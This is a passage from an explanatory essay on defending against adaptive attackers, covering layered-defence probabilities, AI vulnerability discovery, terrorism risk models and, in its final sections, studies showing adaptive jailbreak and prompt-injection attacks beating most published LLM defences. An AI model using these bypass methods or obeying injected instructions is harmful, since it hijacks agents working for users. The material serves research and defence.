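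Attackers can also try more than once. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through k layers, if each layer fails with probability p:

1 − (1 − pᵏ)^N

With ten layers that each fail half the time, there is a 62% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed. Adding ten more layers cuts this to 0.1%, and attackers would need about a million attempts to get back to 62%. A few extra layers can therefore offset a large increase in the number of attacks.

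Today's worms and networks of hijacked computers attempt huge numbers of attacks, but Lohn points out that these are rarely independent. They repeat the same technique, so a target that withstands one usually withstands them all. He worries that AI could make each attack different.

### Weaknesses shared by several layers

The layers may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single weakness opens all ten, for instance because an administrator can reconfigure every one of them from the same poorly protected laptop. The attacker's chance of success is then

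0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%

This is eleven times the chance with independent layers. Adding ten more layers that the laptop also controls would reduce the overall chance only to 1.0%.

An accident is unlikely to hit the one laptop that controls all ten layers, but an intelligent attacker will look for that laptop first, because taking it over is less work than defeating each layer separately. Testing each layer on its own would not reveal this weakness. Layers can also fail together because they share software, a supplier or a password, as in the earlier example, where an attacker could take over all four machines through one flaw.

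Flaws can be related even within a single product. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* gives the example of the banks' secure processors described earlier. These had been around for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had looked at them. After the first attacks appeared in late 2000, researchers soon found many more, and these attacks made the technology largely ineffective.

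### Attackers who learn and defenders who watch

Layers protect much less if the attacker can defeat them one at a time. Suppose there are 15 layers and an attempt on each succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who had to get through all 15 in a single attempt would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. Lohn also considers an attacker who, once they learn how to defeat a layer, can always get past it. This attacker fails only 15 × 19 = 285 times on average before getting through, much like the burglar who could solve a lock dial by dial.

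But each failed attempt may alert the defender. Suppose the defender notices 5% of them, and each time throws the attacker out and repairs every layer. Lohn calculates the attacker's chance of going unnoticed as 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in 2 million. He concludes that even with 100,000 such attackers, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is less than 5%.

This figure is far too low, because Lohn assumes that every attacker fails exactly the average number of times. Some attackers are lucky and need far fewer attempts, and they are the ones most likely to get in. On each attempt, the attacker either breaks the layer, fails and is free to try again, or fails and alerts the defender. The chance of breaking a layer before alerting the defender is therefore

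0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

For 15 layers, this gives a chance of about one in 22,000. Of 100,000 attackers, four or five will get in on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%. The defender would need 22 layers to bring that chance below 5%. Lohn's general conclusion still holds, since stopping 100,000 attackers takes only seven more layers.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor argues that monitoring reverses the saying. If the defender is watching, the attacker has to be perfect, because a single mistake can reveal the intrusion. Monitoring helps only if the defender notices the mistake in time and knows how to respond.

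### What an attack costs

Gaynor's main objection is that the saying divides systems into secure and insecure ones. Every large system has some vulnerability, so by this standard none is secure and anything short of perfection is worthless. Gaynor thinks defenders are winning as long as an undetected break-in costs the attacker more than the assets are worth. Defenders can work toward this without removing any bugs. For example, a company can store passwords only in a scrambled form, which makes a stolen list less valuable. It can also run a program in a sandbox, a restricted environment that an attacker needs a second flaw to escape. Gaynor acknowledges that this approach fails if the defender underestimates the attackers' resources or how much they value the assets.

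Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that most people never face a determined attacker. The internet had about two billion users, so even two million attackers would each have a thousand to deal with. Most users neglect basic precautions, yet most of them escape regular harm. Herley's explanation is that attackers need to make money. Their average gain has to exceed their average cost, including the cost of failed attacks and of turning stolen access into cash. A stolen bank password, for example, is worth little by itself, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. The thief has to recruit someone who will accept the money and send it on by a method the bank can't reverse.

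Sending the same message to a million people costs little more than sending it to a thousand. But when an attack takes work for each victim, the attacker has to know in advance who is worth the trouble. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it brought in.

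Herley calculates how selective an attacker must be to break even. If a share d of the population would make profitable victims and a share T of attacks must succeed, any sign the attacker uses to choose victims must be at least T/d times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sign must be 500 times as common. By comparison, a mammogram, which took decades to develop, is positive only about 14 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

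This argument applies to ordinary users but not to a bank or an army. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* finds that targeted attacks pay when a few users have very high value and the attacker can identify them. Herley accepts that blocking every attack is an appropriate goal when the stakes are high enough. The argument also depends on the cost of attacking one person. If automation made an attack so cheap that one success in 2,000 was enough, the ratio in Herley's example would fall from 500 to 5.

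### How often two searchers find the same flaw

In Anderson's example, the defender has only a 1% chance each year of finding the attacker's bug. Two studies published in 2017 estimated how often different parties find the same bug in practice.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. A private group collected them between 2002 and 2016, and they targeted *zero-day* vulnerabilities, which had no public fix. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the collection. The figure was below 1% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its vulnerability became public, and the median time to write one was only 22 days.

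*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to software makers. Of these, 12.7% were found by at least two independent parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original had higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's testing software and repeated reports by the same person.

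The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people looking for flaws to exploit may search in different places and use different methods than people looking for flaws to report. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that their study shows how often secret flaws become public, but not how often a rival intelligence agency finds them and also keeps them secret.

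Most of these rates are well above Anderson's 1%. This is unsurprising, because some bugs are easier to find than others and everyone tends to find the easy ones first. Even so, an attacker with ten secret flaws who lost 5.7% of them in a year would still have more than nine.

Low overlap also makes fixing flaws one by one less useful. Anderson and Moore describe Eric Rescorla's argument that removing one bug from software with many makes little difference to an attacker's chance of finding another. But they also cite studies of the FreeBSD operating system, which found that people were likely to rediscover its vulnerabilities and that the rate of new discoveries in its unchanged core fell over six years. In that case, repairs seem to have gradually reduced the number of flaws left to find.

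### AI and the backlog of repairs

AI models can now search for flaws much faster than people can. Suppose both sides in Anderson's example could do a thousand times as much testing. The attacker would find about 1,000 bugs a year, but the defender would have a 96% chance of finding all of them. This assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. Anderson's later paper allows for some being much harder to find than others. In its model, a system that has had t hours of testing and repair fails at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the code. If both sides speed up by the same factor, the failure rate falls by enough to offset the attacker's extra testing, and the attacker finds as many bugs as before.

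Both calculations assume that the defender repairs every bug immediately. If programmers could still repair only 10,000 bugs a year and didn't know which ones the attacker had, about 990 of the attacker's 1,000 would remain open.

Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. According to TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead*, the model found one flaw that expert audits of the operating system OpenBSD had missed for 27 years. Anthropic reported in May that the model had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the more serious ones and confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4%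 as high or critical. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security company Tuskira of 1,596 flaws that the project had reported to open-source maintainers over about nine weeks. The project found about 25 verified flaws a day, while maintainers repaired about 1.5. Only about 6% of the reported flaws had a known fix, though some maintainers may have made repairs without announcing them. Maintainers typically acknowledged reports within about five hours, so they were not ignoring them.

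Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked the figures Anthropic has published. The table combines his counts from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings claimed | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
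| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of all findings, but this makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because most findings had not yet reached them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports another 4,866 flaws that maintainers had received but not fixed, which means they had fixed about 4% of those sent to them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger also leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already found the low number of patches strange in June and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details that would explain it.

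Checking the findings takes a lot of time too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, and released a scanner whose results maintainers check themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. That error rate is much higher than the one the reviewers found in May, but it comes from a single project.

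There is less evidence about attackers. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers were known to have used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. The count can't include flaws that attackers have found with AI and kept secret. Banyan Hill's *AI Just Broke One of Software's Oldest Rules*, an investment newsletter, relays Google's report that it had disrupted a criminal group that used AI to help find an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale.

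Attackers are also becoming faster. According to Joos, the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and companies often need two to six weeks to test a fix before installing it. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from a private report of a flaw to a repaired system in a company.

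## Estimating the risk of an attack from past experience

A defender who can't repair every flaw has to decide which to repair first. Engineers who deal with floods or machine failures usually rank dangers by expected loss, which they estimate from past records and expert judgement. This method can fail against an attacker, whose choices depend on what the attacker knows and sometimes on the estimate itself.

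*Probabilistic risk assessment* grew out of studies of nuclear reactor accidents. An analyst draws an event tree, in which each branch is something that may or may not happen, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. If a cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup independently fails to start one time in 1,000, the reactor loses both about once in 100,000 years. The analyst then multiplies the probability of each path by the harm at its end and adds up the results.

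US terrorism analysts have used a short version of this method:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attempts the attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Suppose a railway station has a 2% chance of being attacked in a given year, half of such attacks would succeed, and a successful one would kill 300 people. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 300 = 3 deaths a year.

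After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government created the Department of Homeland Security, and the national laboratories proposed that it use probabilistic risk assessment. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) accepted the method for earthquakes and tornadoes but argued that it can lead to bad decisions about terrorism.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

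In one of Brown and Cox's examples, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns of the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, so he chooses the third. The forecast is self-defeating because the two attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening.

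Another attacker may have little idea what would work and try whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. The experts would be just as accurate if they had ranked the options at random, so even a perfect record of predictions would not be evidence that they understood the attacker.

Secrecy would prevent both problems, but the formula has another weakness. The probability that an attack succeeds depends partly on how long the attacker is willing to wait. Suppose the chance of success changes from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An attacker who strikes on the first day when it is at least 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who holds out for at least 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The same target's "vulnerability" is therefore 0.75 or 0.95, depending on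 the attacker's patience.

### Misleading records of past attacks

A long record of attacks can also mislead the defender. Brown and Cox invented the following record, in which some attackers are better trained than others.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
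| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B than with A. The overall figure for A is high only because most of the elite attackers chose it. A defender who can't tell the two groups apart sees only the bottom row, and wrongly concludes that A is four times as likely to succeed as B. If the defender strengthened its defences against A and all 1,100 attackers who had chosen A switched to B, they would succeed about 919 times instead of 505, assuming that each group's success rate stayed the same.

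That assumption is doubtful. The 91% comes from 11 attacks, and the example does not explain why elite attackers who knew that B worked better nearly always chose A. Perhaps they used B only when they came across a rare opportunity. If so, attackers who had to switch to B would do worse. The defender can't tell whether this is true from the bottom row, however many attacks it contains.

Researchers still estimate attack risks from data on past incidents. *Enhancing maritime transportation security*, for example, applies a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to terrorist attacks at sea.

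### An attacker who does research first

Brown and Cox's main example does not depend on a leaked forecast. An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B, and wants only to succeed. Both sides initially believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. Without a defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each of them.

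Since B is more likely to succeed, a conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose it and recommends spending the whole budget on B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker goes ahead with B. With probability 0.4 the answer is no, and the attacker tries A, which succeeds three times in ten. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

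- defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- defending both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the budget saves 36,000 more lives on average, because it also helps when the attacker's research rules out B.

The recommendation reverses if the attacker's research reveals little. Suppose it can only move B's chance of success to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.35 or 0.25. B's lowest chance is still higher than A's highest, so the attacker always chooses B. Defending only B still saves 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget now saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000. The defender therefore has to know how much the attacker's research could reveal, even if it can't predict the results.

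An attacker who can research both attacks fully has a 28% chance of finding that neither would work, and in that case does not attack. The probability of an attempt therefore falls from 1 to 0.72, and Brown and Cox regarded this as the case with the lowest risk. But with no defences, an attacker who can learn nothing useful kills 600,000 people on average, while a fully informed one kills 720,000, because every attempt now succeeds. With these figures, the attacker's better information benefits the defender only if a failed attack does more than 30% as much harm as a successful one.

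Brown and Cox also concluded that a defender can discourage attacks by credibly revealing its own research and countermeasures. Attackers who no longer expect to find an overlooked opening may not attack.

### The bioterrorism assessment

The Department of Homeland Security used event trees on a large scale to assess the risk of bioterrorism. It completed its first assessment in January 2006, according to an interim report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The department had asked the council to review the work. The council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), lists problems ranging from mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results to basic questions about how to model terrorists.

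In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of that report, the committee objected that the event tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much harm the attack would do. If a new vaccine made one disease nearly harmless, terrorists in such a model could still choose it as often as before. The committee also found false precision in the estimates of harm. The smallpox model followed every possible route of transmission, although the data were far too uncertain to support such detail.

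The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the Department of Homeland Security had corrected it. The department answered that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. Brown and Cox both helped write the council's report, so their article and the report are not independent criticisms.

### The defence of probability judgements

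In *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) pointed out that governments and businesses had relied on probabilistic risk analysis for more than 30 years, in fields from industrial safety to medicine. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) acknowledged that terrorists, unlike nature, may adapt to defences, and discussed game theory as a further tool. But they argued that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or a natural hazard, depends on what the analyst currently knows.

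A good argument for this view is that an analyst who doesn't know what the attacker has learned can still average over the possibilities. In Brown and Cox's own example, an analyst who knows that the attacker can research B will correctly give B a probability of 0.6 and A 0.4. Brown and Cox accepted that analysts can model the attacker's future information, but they objected to experts assigning a probability to the attack directly, without working through the attacker's decision.

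The two sides argued further in the journal *Risk Analysis*. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) quoted a letter in which Ezell called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. Ezell also complained that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Such a counterexample can disprove the claim that the formula is a reliable guide, but it doesn't address Ezell's doubt about the alternatives.

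They also disagreed about how well experts and models predict conflict. Ezell cited a military early-warning project whose targets were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the project in which crude models came close to those targets using whether a country had recently been in conflict and facts such as its population and terrain. A model that always forecasts no change from last year misses every outbreak and every end of a conflict, yet it is right 98% of the time if one country in 50 moves between peace and conflict each year.

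### Defender–attacker–defender models

Analysts can also calculate the attacker's choice instead of asking experts how likely it is. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) proposed a model in which the defender invests in protection, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds. The model also includes chance, because the attack may go wrong, the defender may not detect it in time, and the harm varies. The paper demonstrated the model on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data.

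The National Research Council's committee described a similar model by Gerald Brown and two colleagues. It extends the minimax rule by one move:

min over d of max over a of min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

Here d is the defence, a is the attack and m is the response. For example, the defender might buy 100 million doses of one of two anthrax vaccines, and can then hand out only that vaccine. The calculation produces any probabilities of attack, so experts don't have to supply them.

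The attacker in this model sees the defences and wants to do as much damage as possible, whereas Brown and Cox's attacker cared only about succeeding. This difference changes the answer to their example even if the attacker can't do any research. If the defender protects only B, the attacker switches to A and kills 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 people on average. If the defender protects both, the attacker chooses B and kills 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000 on average.

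The defender still has to supply a list of possible attacks, the damage from each under each defence, the effect of each response, and the limits on both sides' resources. Parnell's model also needs probabilities for the chance events. The committee noted that if the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the defender does better than the model predicts. But the defender may then have spent money defending against attacks that nobody wanted to carry out. An attack missing from the list can also still do more damage than the model predicts.

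Brown, Carlyle and Wood wrote in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (2008) that experience had given them confidence in these methods. Students and staff at the Naval Postgraduate School had carried out more than a hundred studies of infrastructure around the world, according to the National Academies, which published the paper with the council's report. That partly answers Ezell's question about scale, but it doesn't show whether the resulting plans prevented any attacks.

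### Adversarial risk analysis

In many game-theoretic models, each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, thought this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to hide this information. In their method, the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims and beliefs. A computer randomly draws one combination, calculates which attack would suit that attacker best, and repeats this thousands of times. The defender estimates the probability of an attack as the share of draws in which it was the attacker's best option.

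They gave the example of a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. It rates the possible outcomes from 0 to 100:

| | Chance that a hijacking succeeds | Value if no hijacking succeeds | Value if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 10% | 80 | 0 |
| No marshals | 80% | 100 | 10 |

The government considers two types of terrorist, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. In 10,000 draws for each, the first type attempted a hijacking 84% of the time and the second 39%, which gives an overall probability of 75%. At that probability, the expected value is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without. Marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%, so the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

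The attacker's choice also depends on what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua model these levels of reasoning until the defender has no more information to add, then assume a spread-out distribution for the next level. If changing that distribution changes the recommendation, the defender needs more intelligence.

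Their method can recommend exploiting an attacker's mistaken belief. In another example, a defender has divided its resources equally between two sites, and a site's chance of surviving an attack equals its share of the resources. The defender thinks the attacker overestimates the protection at the first site. The method recommends moving 15% of the total to the second site, which the attacker would then choose with probability 0.94. The attacked site's chance of survival rises from 50% to about 63%. But if the attacker knows the real allocation, it will attack the first site, which now has only a 35% chance of surviving.

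Adversarial risk analysis therefore requires more judgements than the simple formula. The defender has to describe the attacker's aims, how likely the attacker thinks an attack is to succeed, and what the attacker believes about the defender. Rios and Rios Insua acknowledged that the calculations for very complex real problems would be intractable without approximations.

### Robust optimisation

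Brown and Cox recommended *robust optimisation* for defenders who can't settle on one set of probabilities. The defender lists all the probabilities that are consistent with what it knows, called the uncertainty set, and chooses the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst of these cases. In their example, the probability of attack A is 0, 0.4 or 0.3, depending on whether the attacker can learn nothing useful, can research B, or can research both and prefers A if both would work. Their figures give these expected deaths:

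| Defence | Attacker learns nothing useful | Attacker researches B | Attacker researches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Only B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Defending both has the smallest worst case, 144,000 deaths. But if the attacker can learn nothing useful, it results in 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only B.

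The defender no longer has to choose a single probability for each attack, but it still has to estimate the damage and decide what to include in the uncertainty set. If the set is too small, it may leave out what the attacker knows, but if it is too large, an implausible case can determine the whole plan.

Suppose the defender has ruled out the last column and thinks the other two are equally likely. Defending only B then leads to 120,000 expected deaths and defending both leads to 132,000, so an analyst who trusts the even odds will defend only B. An analyst using robust optimisation would ignore the odds and still defend both, because the worst case is 144,000 deaths with both defended and 180,000 with only B defended. The better choice depends on whether the defender has any evidence for the even odds.

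## Testing a defence with attackers who adapt to it

Researchers can test a machine-learning model's defence as often as they like, first against a fixed list of attacks and then against an attacker who studies the defence and adjusts, and compare the results directly. This cannot be done with terrorism, because nobody can rerun a year with a different defence to see what the attackers would have done instead.

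The attacks take three main forms. An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. A *jailbreak* is a request worded so that a chatbot gives help its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other text so that a model working for someone else follows it.

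### Earlier results with images

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all of them. A year later, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, which an attacker can use to find the small change to the input that most increases the model's error. This stopped the standard attacks, which follow the gradient, but inputs that caused errors still existed. The three researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

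In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more defences. The designers had already tested these defences with adaptive attacks but had missed the weaknesses.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same for twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the defences add protective wording to the prompt. Prompt sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Three others train the model on examples of attacks, and four use a separate detector to screen the model's inputs or outputs.

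The remaining two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of them, MELON, runs the model a second time with the same outside text but a harmless dummy task. If the model takes the same actions again, the user's request can't have caused them, so the text probably contains an injection.

Most of the original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The designers had usually tested their defences against fixed collections of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that were not adapted to the defence.

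Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations, reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks, search methods have a model vary the most promising attempts so far, and in the fourth kind, people write the attacks themselves. In all four, the attacker chooses the next attempt based on how the defended system responds.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, let through 96% of them, compared with 2% of the fixed attacks in a public benchmark. StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which also rely on training, failed in every case. On one model, MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about it and 95% of the time against one who did, as one would expect from Kerckhoffs's principle.

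In the AgentDojo benchmark, models do office tasks using tools such as email and a calendar. The table shows how often attacks on two models with various defences succeeded in this benchmark. The adaptive attack was an automated search with up to 800 tries per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
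|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so anyone who tested only with that attack and that model would have given every defence a perfect score.

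The fixed attack used a single template, so part of the gap between the columns comes from the number of tries rather than from learning. But the search's successful attacks on Gemini took few tries, with a median of 13 without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. Some defences also severely disrupted ordinary work. With Protect AI or PIGuard switched on, Gemini completed 39% of the benchmark's tasks instead of 74%.

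For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge, although nobody told them which defence, if any, they faced.

A smaller study by Zhan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2025. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), its attacks bypassed all eight injection defences it tested, with success rates above 50%.

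### Why training on known attacks failed

A model that has learned from examples usually handles new cases well when they resemble those examples, so an attacker has good reason to look for cases that don't. Nasr and colleagues add that the public collections of attacks are small, so a model can learn to recognise the attacks in them without learning to resist attacks in general.

The difference resembles the one between average and worst-case loss. Let θ stand for the model's internal settings and L(θ, a) for the harm that attack a does to it. The two ways of training are then

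known attacks: min over θ of the average of L(θ, a), over the attacks on a list

adversarial training: min over θ of max L(θ, a), over the attacks within reach

In adversarial training, a program searches for the most harmful attack on the current version of the model, the model learns to resist it, and the search starts again. Nasr and colleagues write that this is the only method that has produced meaningful robustness with images, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

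A longer list of attacks doesn't necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with attacks neither had seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

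With 40 tasks, a gap of eight could be chance, though the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other set-ups. The researchers' explanation is that a tool that has found a working trick tends to reuse it with different wording, so thousands of attacks may amount to a few techniques. They built a system that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. After retraining, attackers with about 250 tries succeeded in at most 10% of the same 40 tasks.

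Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, used adversarial training against prompt injection. For each training example, a program made 240 attempts to find an injection that worked on the current version of a small model. They then trained a larger model on these injections and tested it with an adaptive attack that used a different method from the training. With up to 800 tries per case, the attack succeeded in 8.8% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 78.8% after Meta-SecAlign's training. The larger model did about as well on ordinary tasks as before.

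The larger model learned from a fixed list, so a list can work if the attacks in it are strong enough, but the training objective also mattered. Meta-SecAlign's training rewards safe answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour, so that it stays useful. But the original model often obeys injections, so Chen and colleagues instead kept the model close to what the original would have done without the injection. In another test of the larger model, training on stronger attacks alone reduced the attackers' success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new objective reduced it to 13.3%.

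The 8.8% rate comes from only seven cases out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. The team that designed the defence also ran the attacks, as the designers of the thirteen defences in Tramèr's study had. The method also relies on the system always indicating which text the model should trust. In many of the attacks that still worked, the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task.

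### Defences that raise the attacker's costs

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They argued that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in 24 hours. But a breakable defence may still be useful if breaking it costs the attacker more than it brings in, as Gaynor argued about information security in general.

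Adapting an attack to many defences takes very little effort. *PIArena* (2026) tested an adaptive attack on seven defences. The attack needed an average of one to two rounds of refinement per case against six of them, and 4.6 against SecAlign++, the most resistant. Each case took about eight seconds.

Chen and colleagues' training raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, and the average number of tries from 109 to 227. These averages exclude failed attacks. If the attacker uses all 800 tries on every case where the attack fails, and those tries are counted, each success takes roughly 300 tries before the training and 8,600 after it. The training therefore raises the attacker's costs much more than the published averages show.

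Whether this is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A swindler who expects a few cents from each mailbox would give up, but the expense would matter little to someone targeting a company's payment system. The attack is also getting cheaper. Chen and colleagues released a version that runs on cheaper models and makes 800 tries on each of 80 cases for less than $200 in total, or $2.50 a case, though a weaker attacking model may succeed less often. They also found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help construct attacks, while some models from Chinese developers did not.

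*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a measure that gives successful attacks less weight the more steps they take. With the setting used in its experiments, a successful attack that uses the whole step budget still counts as 0.8 of a success, so attacks that succeed in few steps score only slightly higher than those that need many.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Because an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, some designs limit what a deceived model can do. CaMeL, for example, plans its steps from the user's request before the model reads any outside text. If the user asks for a summary of a document, the plan contains no step for sending email, so an injected instruction to email the user's files to a stranger has no effect. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

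Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their study because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen test cases. They noted that these designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) objected that researchers had tested these designs mainly with fixed attacks, as they had tested the defences that later failed. They therefore ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks each action against rules that a language model writes and updates. They tried to persuade the model to permit a harmful action.

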